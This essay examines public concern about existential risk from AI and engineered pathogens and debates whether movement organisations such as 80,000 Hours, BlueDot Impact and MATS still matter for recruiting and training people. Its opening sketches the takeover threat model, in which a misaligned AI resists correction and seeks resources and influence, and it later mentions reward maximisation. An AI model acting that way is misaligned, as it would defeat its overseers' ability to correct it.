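# Public concern about existential risk and the role of movement organisations

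## How a specialist worry became a public one

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, his definition covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cut short its potential. A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived, while a war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered.

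Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and asks, for instance, whether to judge a catastrophe by how history turns out or by humanity's prospects at the time. Pollsters mostly avoid the difficulty by asking only about extinction, a narrower concept but one that respondents can understand without a long explanation.

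Two possible causes, advanced artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, have drawn most of the attention of people who work on existential risk.

### Why AI and engineered pathogens

The argument about AI starts from the prospect of systems that outperform people at every cognitive task, including designing better AI. Developers train such systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so they cannot be sure that a system has the goals they intended. Researchers call trying to ensure that it does "alignment". A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to keep itself running and to acquire money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any goal. People who tried to correct it would be obstacles, and they might fail if the system were better than them at planning and persuasion.

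Early researchers also expected AI progress to accelerate sharply at some point, leaving little time to notice and repair mistakes. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, illustrate the idea with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that went from below champion level at the board game Go to well above it after a few dozen hours of training. Many of the people who became influential in the field from about 2015 still took the danger seriously, but they expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problem was less difficult. Critics outside the field have often called the whole scenario speculative.

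An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other disease agent that people have deliberately made or altered. Two reasons for doubting that natural diseases will wipe out humanity offer little reassurance about a disease designed to do harm: humanity has lived with natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, and natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. Killing everyone, including people on remote islands, would still be very hard, so part of the concern is that civilisation could collapse and never recover. Biosecurity is work to prevent or withstand deliberate, accidental or engineered outbreaks.

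The two dangers overlap, since AI could help people make bioweapons. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023), the journalist Dan Bova included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics in a list of AI dangers taken from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

### From mailing lists to the streets

For most of its history, the worry about AI was confined to very few people, some of whom began as enthusiasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute turned to countering the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cause enormous harm. Bostrom founded the Future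 of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year. Members of the two institutes debated on mailing lists. Many were sympathetic to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the use of technology to change human nature. Yudkowsky's essays later gave rise to LessWrong, an online forum devoted to clear reasoning, whose users call themselves rationalists.

Effective altruism (EA) brought more people and far more money to the cause. Oxford academics coined the name in 2011 for a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. Many early members gave to charities working on global poverty. A growing number concluded that preventing extinction might do even more good, because so many future lives depend on it.

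Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to more readers, including people with the means to act on it. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and helped to found OpenAI. The foundation Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

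The people who feared the technology were often close to the people who built it, and some did both. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before he left to start a competitor, Anthropic. Some members of the movement still ask whether its early work reduced the danger or helped create it.

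Most people first heard of the subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its conversational AI system, in November 2022. The following spring, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder, resigned from Google and cited his growing concern about the risks.

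On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that was deliberately kept to one sentence. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) includes part of the preamble, where the organisers said that people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that they wanted to remove that obstacle. The single sentence also left out everything the signatories might have disagreed on, including what to do about the risk.

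The statement drew its force from its signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them, along with specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. After May 2023 it was hard to describe fear of extinction from AI as the preoccupation of an internet forum, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement. Cynics suspected it was a form of advertising.

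Some in the founding movement had not expected the public to be receptive. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. 80,000 Hours, an EA-linked charity, responded with *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. The charity's staff had worried for ten years about sounding like science fiction, and they now wondered whether they still needed to.

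Concern has since grown, on at least one measure. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies public awareness of these dangers, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in the latest survey in 2026, though the samples are small.

Protest also grew. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, held its first British demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Two people took part, one of whom, Joseph Miller, described it in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a local newspaper report from September 2026. When the report appeared, tens of thousands of people had just signed up after news of AI agents hacking companies and stark warnings of extinction. In November, hundreds marched in London, according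 to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026), a report by the Turkish state news agency.

American protests have been numerous but small. In March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, then moved on to OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put the crowd in the dozens. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, gave human extinction as the reason for the protest, and Futurism quotes him calling it the biggest American AI safety protest up to that time.

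On 20 October activists held rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). On their placards, they complained about unelected technology companies and the water that data centres use. The organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August, and its founders came from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national trade unions. Those backgrounds are very different from Oxford philosophy and LessWrong, and people can join a protest against AI without having extinction in mind.

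### What the organisations do

A movement organisation exists to bring people to a cause and help them act on it. Those concerned with existential risk developed in a field that had no university departments, standard textbooks or recognised qualifications, so funders paid instead for online courses, discussion forums, and training programmes run by people from outside the usual academic paths. Funders call this field-building or capacity-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than working on it directly.

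The organisation 80,000 Hours gives career advice and takes its name from the approximate length of a working life. It publishes a ranking of the world's most pressing problems, which had AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top in 2023, and advises readers on how to find work on them. BlueDot Impact teaches courses, chiefly online, for people who want to understand AI safety or biosecurity and perhaps work in the field. MATS offers more advanced training. Campos and Schiff, who use its earlier name, SERI MATS, describe six-month programmes in which experienced mentors teach candidates AI safety research skills.

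The Centre for Effective Altruism supports student groups at universities and runs conferences where newcomers can meet people already in the field. Its work covers all of effective altruism, including global poverty and animal welfare, so a student who comes for one cause may become more interested in another.

Public campaigns address citizens and politicians, and seek political pressure rather than the career changes that the training programmes encourage. PauseAI organises demonstrations, ControlAI presses legislators to act on the danger of superintelligence, and Humans First also campaigns publicly on AI. According to Campos and Schiff, the movement turned towards traditional activism after ChatGPT's release, having previously sought influence mostly through research, philanthropy and industry contacts.

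A few funders support many of these organisations. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so its judgement about what works has done much to determine which organisations exist.

The categories overlap. The Center for AI Safety does research, field-building and advocacy, and one person may pass through several organisations. A person's pathway is the sequence of influences and steps from first hearing of a cause to working or campaigning on it. It might run from a news story to a podcast, then to a course, a conference and a job.

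### Two questions

How far and how deeply has the concern spread? So many people have now heard the argument from newspapers or the heads of AI companies. What do the organisations that recruited and taught the first people to hold the concern still add?

How widespread public concern appears to be depends on how pollsters ask about it. They can name a risk and ask whether people are worried about it, which measures prompted concern, or ask what worries people and see whether they mention the risk themselves, which measures unprompted concern. Prompting can inflate the numbers. In an April 2023 poll, YouGov found slightly more people concerned about AI ending the human race than about the human race ending at all, although the second possibility includes the first.

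The depth of public concern depends partly on salience, the weight people give an issue compared with others. People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction and still give other issues more weight. In the poll behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of American voters thought such an extinction likely, while 6% placed AI among their top two issues.

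The question about organisations is one of counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. If a friend drives someone to the station, and the bus would have arrived five minutes later, the lift has saved five minutes, not the whole walk. Likewise, a course deserves little credit for a researcher who would have entered the field anyway, but a good deal for one who would otherwise have gone into banking.

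The reasoning is simple, but people often disagree bitterly about how to apply it. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics inside the movement say the grant helped the company accelerate AI and so increased the danger. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere or raised it slightly earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's approach to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

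Campos and Schiff also note that nobody can learn from repeated extinctions, so funders rely on indirect indicators, which they choose based on prior views about what makes catastrophe more or less likely. An organisation may even be unable to tell whether its effect is good or bad. Lightcone Infrastructure, which is central to this community, closed one of its core programmes because of that doubt.

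People who care about these risks have four main views on what the organisations still add. Some think the cause has outgrown the movement that founded it and can now rely on ordinary professional, academic and political institutions. Others say recruiting and training matter more as interest grows, because public worry alone does not produce people with the skills to reduce the danger. Defenders of effective altruism argue that the world still needs its way of thinking for important unsettled questions that few others are trying to answer. Campaigners believe the task now is to build a mass political movement, which some of their allies think is a mistake.

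## The view that the cause no longer needs its founding movement

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) that until quite recently, most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A student who took the danger seriously had to look outside the university for arguments, money and colleagues, and mostly found them among effective altruists and rationalists. The argument that the cause no longer needs the movement rests on how much of this has changed.

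An ambitious graduate no longer has to be unusually altruistic to want a job in technical safety research. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students. Applications to MATS, the research training programme, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. MacAskill (2025) reports in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that some employers offer technical safety researchers a starting package of about $1 million a year, including equity.

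### The argument that the job is done

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, disagrees with this view but has set out a favourable version of it. The argument is that effective altruists gained valuable time by recognising AI's importance roughly a decade before other people, but now that they have identified the key problem, "we no longer need the exploratory tools of EA". MacAskill encounters this attitude at Constellation, an office for people working on AI safety, and elsewhere. Some people there see EA as a legacy movement that can fade away without much loss. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025), an essay critical of the trend, summarises the attitude as "thanks; we'll take it from here".

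Others favour an amicable separation. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, suggested that effective altruism (EA) and AI safety should grow into new fields rather than into each other. A commenter compared EA to a university, where people learn how they might do good before leaving to do it. Charities worked on global health and animal welfare long before EA existed, so nobody has to join the movement to work on either. The commenter expected the same to become true of AI safety, though newcomers would still need EA to learn how they might do good.

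Some organisers have already left EA groups to work on AI safety. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania and joined the EA club's online chat, he found nobody there. By 2024 the former organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026). A former organiser of Stanford's EA group, who went on to help run AI safety groups around Boston, argues in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* that people who could do either well generally achieve more by building the AI safety field than by building the EA movement.

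The old route into the work was also long, and it is a lot to ask of someone a safety organisation wants to hire to do its accounts. Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours who wants to revive EA communities, described the route in a 2026 essay. Recruiters might begin with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give money to save distant ones. They would then cover randomised trials, animal welfare and nuclear near-misses before reaching AI.

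These are good arguments for separating AI safety from effective altruism, but much weaker ones for doing without movement organisations altogether. MATS is itself a movement organisation, and a small group of EA-aligned donors pays for much of the training for alignment researchers. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that American federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research. If the donors stopped giving because they thought the job was done, many of those new applicants might have nowhere to apply. AI companies might not fill the gap, since they fund established researchers but do not focus on teaching newcomers, according to ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding*, though the fund supports independent research and so has an interest in making this argument.

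The cause could give up the movement's recruitment more easily than its training. In its early days Apollo Research, an AI safety non-profit, had many more good applicants than it could hire, and *There should be more AI safety orgs* also describes training programmes turning away strong candidates. Where the shortage is of jobs and training places, persuading more people to apply does little good.

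A further reply is that the forecasts about AI may be wrong. *Why EA community building* argues for keeping both kinds of student group because they attract different people and because a network of people who care about doing good would still be useful if the expected dangers never came. MacAskill separately defends effective altruism by objecting that a specialised field will neglect unsettled moral questions.

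### 80,000 Hours' change of focus

80,000 Hours had done more than any other organisation to advise people on choosing between causes. In March 2025, its staff announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that they would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. They had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. They now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence the transition before laws and norms were settled.

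The staff said they would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would do less to build the EA community. Existing articles would stay online, and the job board would still list other work, but with a higher bar. They would still cover biosecurity where AI affected it. They conceded that other causes would become more neglected, and invited someone else to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. They said their values had not changed and called the decision a bet that might not pay off.

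*The Soul of EA is in Trouble* treats the announcement as the clearest sign of the trend. If the core of effective altruism is comparing causes, an organisation that stops comparing them is in effect declaring the analysis finished. Koehler, who directs 80,000 Hours' web programme, replied that people and organisations have always needed to aim at some intermediate outcome to do good. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), she wrote that her team should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community.

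Koehler has the stronger argument, at least on what the decision implies about organisations. Her colleagues concluded that one cause matters most, but they did not conclude that people would find their way into it without help. They planned to do more headhunting and more active outreach to promising candidates.

### FTX and the effective altruism label

Some critics go further and say the movement now harms the cause. Their best-known example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His FTX Future Fund had supported work on existential risk, including a summer programme in Berkeley where teenagers heard about the dangers of AI.

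Critics of the movement who otherwise agreed on little used the scandal against it. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published a month after the collapse, the computer scientist and AI industry critic Timnit Gebru (2022) complained that the crypto scandal had drawn attention away from the movement's influence on AI research, which she found alarming. In *The past and future of AI safety*, an opponent of SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI, dismissed the safety movement as the project of billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Coefficient Giving.

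In Washington, the EA label may be a handicap even with politicians who favour regulation. A former Biden administration official told Politico that "on the left they think EAs are the devil", while people in Silicon Valley place them close to the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) repeats the remark, which is one person's impression. The same article quotes Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make online videos about AI safety, as saying that the reaction everywhere else is "Who are you guys?" Most voters are unlikely to resent the movement because they have never heard of it.

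Reports of mistreatment have added to the bad feeling over FTX. 34th Street Magazine cites a 2023 TIME investigation that documented seven accounts of sexual harassment, coercion or assault within the movement. 34th Street also interviewed a woman who withdrew after men at the Berkeley programme repeatedly challenged her feminism, one of them until she cried. Brian Berkey, a philosopher sympathetic to EA, admitted that the movement had often failed to condemn such behaviour but doubted that the problem was unique to it.

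In a 2023 survey of AI safety experts by Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, most respondents agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand. They were evenly split on whether people outside EA who did important safety work viewed the movement favourably or unfavourably, with several choosing neutral. Most also thought that engaging with EA improved people's safety work. Only 19 of the 54 experts invited had replied, and the centre's staff knew of all of them, so they were probably friendlier to EA than the field as a whole. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a more neutral group, and their advice to drop the brand is stronger evidence.

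Defenders of the movement reply that it has done some of this damage to itself. Reardon blames effective altruists who were too ashamed after FTX's collapse to answer their critics. He says the collapse also sped up two changes already under way: the growing consensus that AI mattered most, and the attempt to make AI safety an ordinary profession in which nobody was asked to take a giving pledge or become vegan. He considers that attempt worthwhile but says FTX turned an experiment into "the only lifeboat in a storm". MacAskill thinks worrying about the brand has mainly weakened public discussion within EA. He expects the movement to attract controversy whatever it does, and would rather its members said what they believed.

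Even if the critics are right about the label, an organisation can drop it and go on teaching the same course. But the association may be hard to escape, as Transformer notes that public perceptions of AI safety have become difficult to separate from those of EA. People who discover an undisclosed connection may also trust the organisation less than if it had been open from the start.

### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

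Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how advanced AI might develop, what people should do about it, and whether the safety community had made any big mistakes. He reports in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024) that nine thought the community had relied too much on theoretical argument and eight thought it was too insular.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind criticised long chains of untested abstract reasoning. One of his examples came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned that an AI trained through rewards would set out to maximise the reward itself. Turner said some systems might do this, but nothing in the method guaranteed it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the early theorists, who had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A reader on LessWrong countered that some experiments had been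 possible for years, such as looking for weaknesses in the Go-playing programs available from 2017. Hubinger thinks the best work is now all empirical, so the complaint about untested reasoning applies much less to the field today.

Insularity has lasted longer. The respondents described a community that was quick to dismiss researchers concerned with AI's present harms, published on its own forums instead of in journals, and used off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, suspected that some members preferred to be insular. At the end of 2025, Transformer found that funders and researchers still lived and worked in the same few places. Academic specialists in language technology complained that newly trained safety researchers were rediscovering existing methods. Newcomers who learned the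 subject in an ordinary university department might know the earlier work.

McLean acknowledges the survey's limits. He chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinion and partly because he could reach them easily. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although many respondents criticised it. He did not raise every topic with everyone, so the counts are minimums, and the other eight experts did not necessarily approve of the community's use of theory.

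The respondents also disagreed with one another. Four thought some public voices were too extreme or strange, while Krueger thought the community was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) sides with Krueger, citing ControlAI's experience in Britain. The group ignored advice to talk about current issues instead of extinction, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in just over a year and won the support of 112. But ControlAI is also a movement organisation, and most of the remedies that McLean's respondents proposed, such as working with academics and other campaigners, would change the organisations without getting rid of them.

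### Did the movement help to build the danger?

A more serious charge is that people who feared advanced AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of McLean's respondents thought it was probably bad that the three companies existed. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, asked what people would think if founders deeply worried about climate change had started the three biggest oil companies. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

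The movement's influence included *Superintelligence*, a book written as a warning that partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. According to Alexander, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, when Anthropic raised $580 million early in its history, most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promise to be more careful than its rivals. Many safety researchers went to work for the companies, where they may profit from the companies' success and where contracts limit what they can say in public, in some cases for life. Gebru blames the movement for a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

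Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's respondents, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and drew policymakers' attention to it. Others might have founded similar companies a little later anyway, so the charge is as hard to settle as the dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

Even if the charge is true, closing the organisations now would not undo the harm. It matters more whether they still send the companies people who would not otherwise go. The companies pay so well that they hardly need a charity's help with recruitment, though a charity's recommendation may reassure a candidate with doubts. 80,000 Hours lists work at an AI company among the jobs where a person could accidentally do a lot of harm, and says its core ideas are especially important there. The movement's history is a good reason to distrust its judgement,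 but a field without the movement would not necessarily be more wary of the companies.

### What must be true for the view to hold

For this view to be right, capable people would have to keep entering the field after the movement's organisations stopped recruiting and training them. The rise in applications to MATS is encouraging, but some applicants may have come through those organisations' student groups or online courses, so data on how people enter the field matter.

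The newcomers would also have to choose useful work without the organisations' help, which is harder because a job in "AI safety" may involve preventing extinction or preventing petty scams. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes meeting people who had completed a BlueDot Impact course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. This is only an anecdote, and it also counts against the organisations, since one of them had taught these people. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, complains that most training programmes prepare people for research when the field also needs other kinds of staff. The organisations are imperfect guides, but the view holds only if newcomers would choose at least as well by relying only on the news, their university and the jobs on offer.

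## The view that recruiting and training matter more as interest grows

Someone who reads about human extinction in a newspaper and wants to help prevent it still has to find out which problems are unsolved, learn enough to work on one, and find somebody willing to pay for the work. News coverage puts more people in that position but doesn't help them with these steps. Field-builders therefore conclude that they have more to do as concern rises.

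Bergal (2026), who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, makes this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. She thinks many of the people now joining the larger safety organisations could achieve more by founding field-building organisations or being among their first employees. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives much the same advice. The charity's staff estimate that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. They credit field-builders with much of that growth, but accept that some of it came from the general surge of interest in AI.

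These two opinions are not independent. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, along with MATS, BlueDot Impact, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many student groups, and 80,000 Hours thanks Bergal for comments on a draft. The four endorsements Bergal prints come from two of her colleagues and two people at Redwood Research, a safety research group for which the foundation's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million. These ties don't make the argument wrong. The foundation also pays for research, and could move money there if it thought field-building was failing. Bergal once divided her time between the two kinds of grant, and chose field-building because it seemed to her several times more effective, though she thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved since. Still, a grantmaker who had concluded the opposite would probably not have written the essay.

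### The multiplier argument

A researcher with a few weeks to spare could spend them on her own research or on persuading an equally able friend to enter the field. If the friend agrees and stays for a whole career, the field gains decades of work in exchange for a few weeks of hers. Bergal calls this the multiplier effect, since the researcher has nearly doubled her lifetime contribution.

The argument depends on the value of the work a researcher gives up. An outstanding researcher gives up more than an average one, and her friend may be less able than she is. Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work and relies on her own and her colleagues' intuitions. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks well of field-building but told her he did not know how many of the people she had in mind could found such an organisation. Ryan Greenblatt,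 Redwood's chief scientist, would like researchers to spend more of their time helping newcomers while continuing their research, which would reduce how much they give up.

The other premise is that people are reasonably easy to persuade. Bergal's main evidence that careers can be reliably influenced, and don't depend too much on chance, is a 2023 survey by her team in which 60% of respondents named something the team was funding among their four main influences. She has also noticed that a few books and videos have enormous influence and most have little, whereas a course or retreat can change people's plans without being exceptionally good. If she is right, people with ordinary organising ability can do useful field-building, and they may not be giving up brilliant research to do it.

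80,000 Hours gives BlueDot Impact as an example. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for roughly 100 careers, which is a lot for a staff of seven.

But the 10% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. At 1%, BlueDot would deserve credit for about ten careers, not many more than the seven its employees might have had in direct work. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that the entire field had over a thousand people in 2025. Unless almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, either the field has grown a great deal since then or the two counts are based on different definitions of the work.

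### More people reached, perhaps fewer changed

The disagreement with those who think the job is done comes down to a short formula:

Effect = people reached × share who change course because of the organisation × value of each change

As concern spreads, an organisation can reach more people, but it is harder to predict how the share who change their plans will be affected. 80,000 Hours points out that many people are already worried about AI, so anyone making the case for working on it no longer has to start from nothing. But those people are also more likely to find the field without help.

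Growth in the number of people an organisation reaches can be offset by a fall in the share who change course because of it, as some invented figures show. An organisation that reaches 1,000 people and changes the course of 5% of them has changed the course of 50 people. If interest grows and it reaches 5,000 people but changes the course of only 2%, the total doubles to 100. If the share falls to 1%, the total is 50 again, and the organisation has to teach five times as many people for the same result.

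Both sides can therefore accept that more people now enter the field without help. Field-builders need only show that the number of people they reach has grown by a larger factor than the share of those people they influence has fallen. A rise in applications does not show this, because an organisation with a fixed number of places does not teach more people when more apply. It can choose better applicants, but the best may also be the most likely to enter the field without its help.

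An organisation can try to keep the share high by looking for people who have not already come to it because of the news. Several of the priorities Bergal lists would do that. She wants written and video material for new audiences, introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics, and programmes for mid-career professionals. She also wants retreats where promising students can meet people who already work on AI safety, and events that bring together people who disagree about AI.

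The foundation's standing call for applications, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is broader still. It covers courses, fellowships, local groups, podcasts, documentaries, career advice and shared offices, and it explicitly includes help for people from outside computer science. Its hypothetical examples include a retreat for law students and a conference for economists. A law student who has read about extinction from AI may not know that people in the field want to recruit lawyers, so a retreat could change her plans even if she is already worried.

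### Will AI overtake the newcomers?

The multiplier argument depends on recruits contributing for a whole career, but AI may overtake them before then. A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment.

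Much of the evidence published since then favours the commenter. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The exact percentage warrants some caution because Anthropic relied on Claude to rate how much Claude had done.

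An 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic's research by METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, reached a similar conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the assessors analyse the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

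At OpenAI, AI already does some of the work that a junior researcher might have done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents are still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running trained models.

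This applies to safety research too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in April 2026 in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. One exercise with a clear score represents only a small part of safety research, but a newcomer might expect to start on that kind of exercise.

The usual reply is that newcomers become useful quickly. One commenter on Bergal's essay had often seen people, including some university students, go from first involvement to useful work in less than a year. The commenter thought the objection mattered mainly for programmes aimed at high school students. Another said that even some high school students took less than a year. These recollections of successful cases show that a quick start is possible, but not how common it is.

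Whether a year is quick enough depends on how much time remains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recruiter spends a month on each person she tries to persuade, that one in twelve agrees, and that a recruit needs a year of training. Finding each recruit therefore takes her a year. If AI takes over the work after 30 years, the recruit contributes 29 years of work. If it does so after three years, the recruit contributes two. If it does so after two, the recruit contributes only one, and the recruiter might as well have spent her year doing the work herself.

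A person who starts in January 2027 and needs a year to become useful would have about two months to contribute before OpenAI's target date. OpenAI may miss that target, and the system it describes would still work under human supervision, so people could still contribute afterwards. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR's findings persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and anyone who agrees with them should be reluctant to recruit first-year undergraduates for research careers.

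A better reply is that the field needs much besides research. Another commenter thought people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the danger and what might reduce it. The original objector conceded that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but added that newcomers who cannot help with research will struggle to find mentors, because mentors gain little from working with them.

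Recent figures support Clay's complaint that most programmes train researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Most of the training is therefore for the work that AI seems most likely to take over first. Some organisations have begun to adjust. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it is adapting its training programmes to support careers outside research and policy.

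### Mentors, jobs and new money

Even newcomers who learn quickly need jobs, and if the number of jobs is fixed, each one hired keeps somebody else out. The gain is then only the difference between how much the two would contribute. 80,000 Hours replies that this difference is often large. Some vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, but few of them have what the employer wants, and those who do tend to receive several offers.

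The charity gives the example of IAPS, which received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship. At the same time, IAPS was trying to hire someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people. This is good evidence that the field lacks particular skills, but it does little to support recruiting in general, because more aspiring researchers would not help an organisation that cannot find a competent manager among its applicants.

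Training also takes experienced people's time. 80,000 Hours says the field has many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage others even when they would be more useful doing something else. Past a certain point, each extra trainee either gets less attention or takes a senior researcher away from more valuable work, which reduces the multiplier.

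Money could relieve some of the shortage of jobs, and funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed a combined $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion to these areas in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. By comparison, it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes combined in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Its biosecurity grants have also grown, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

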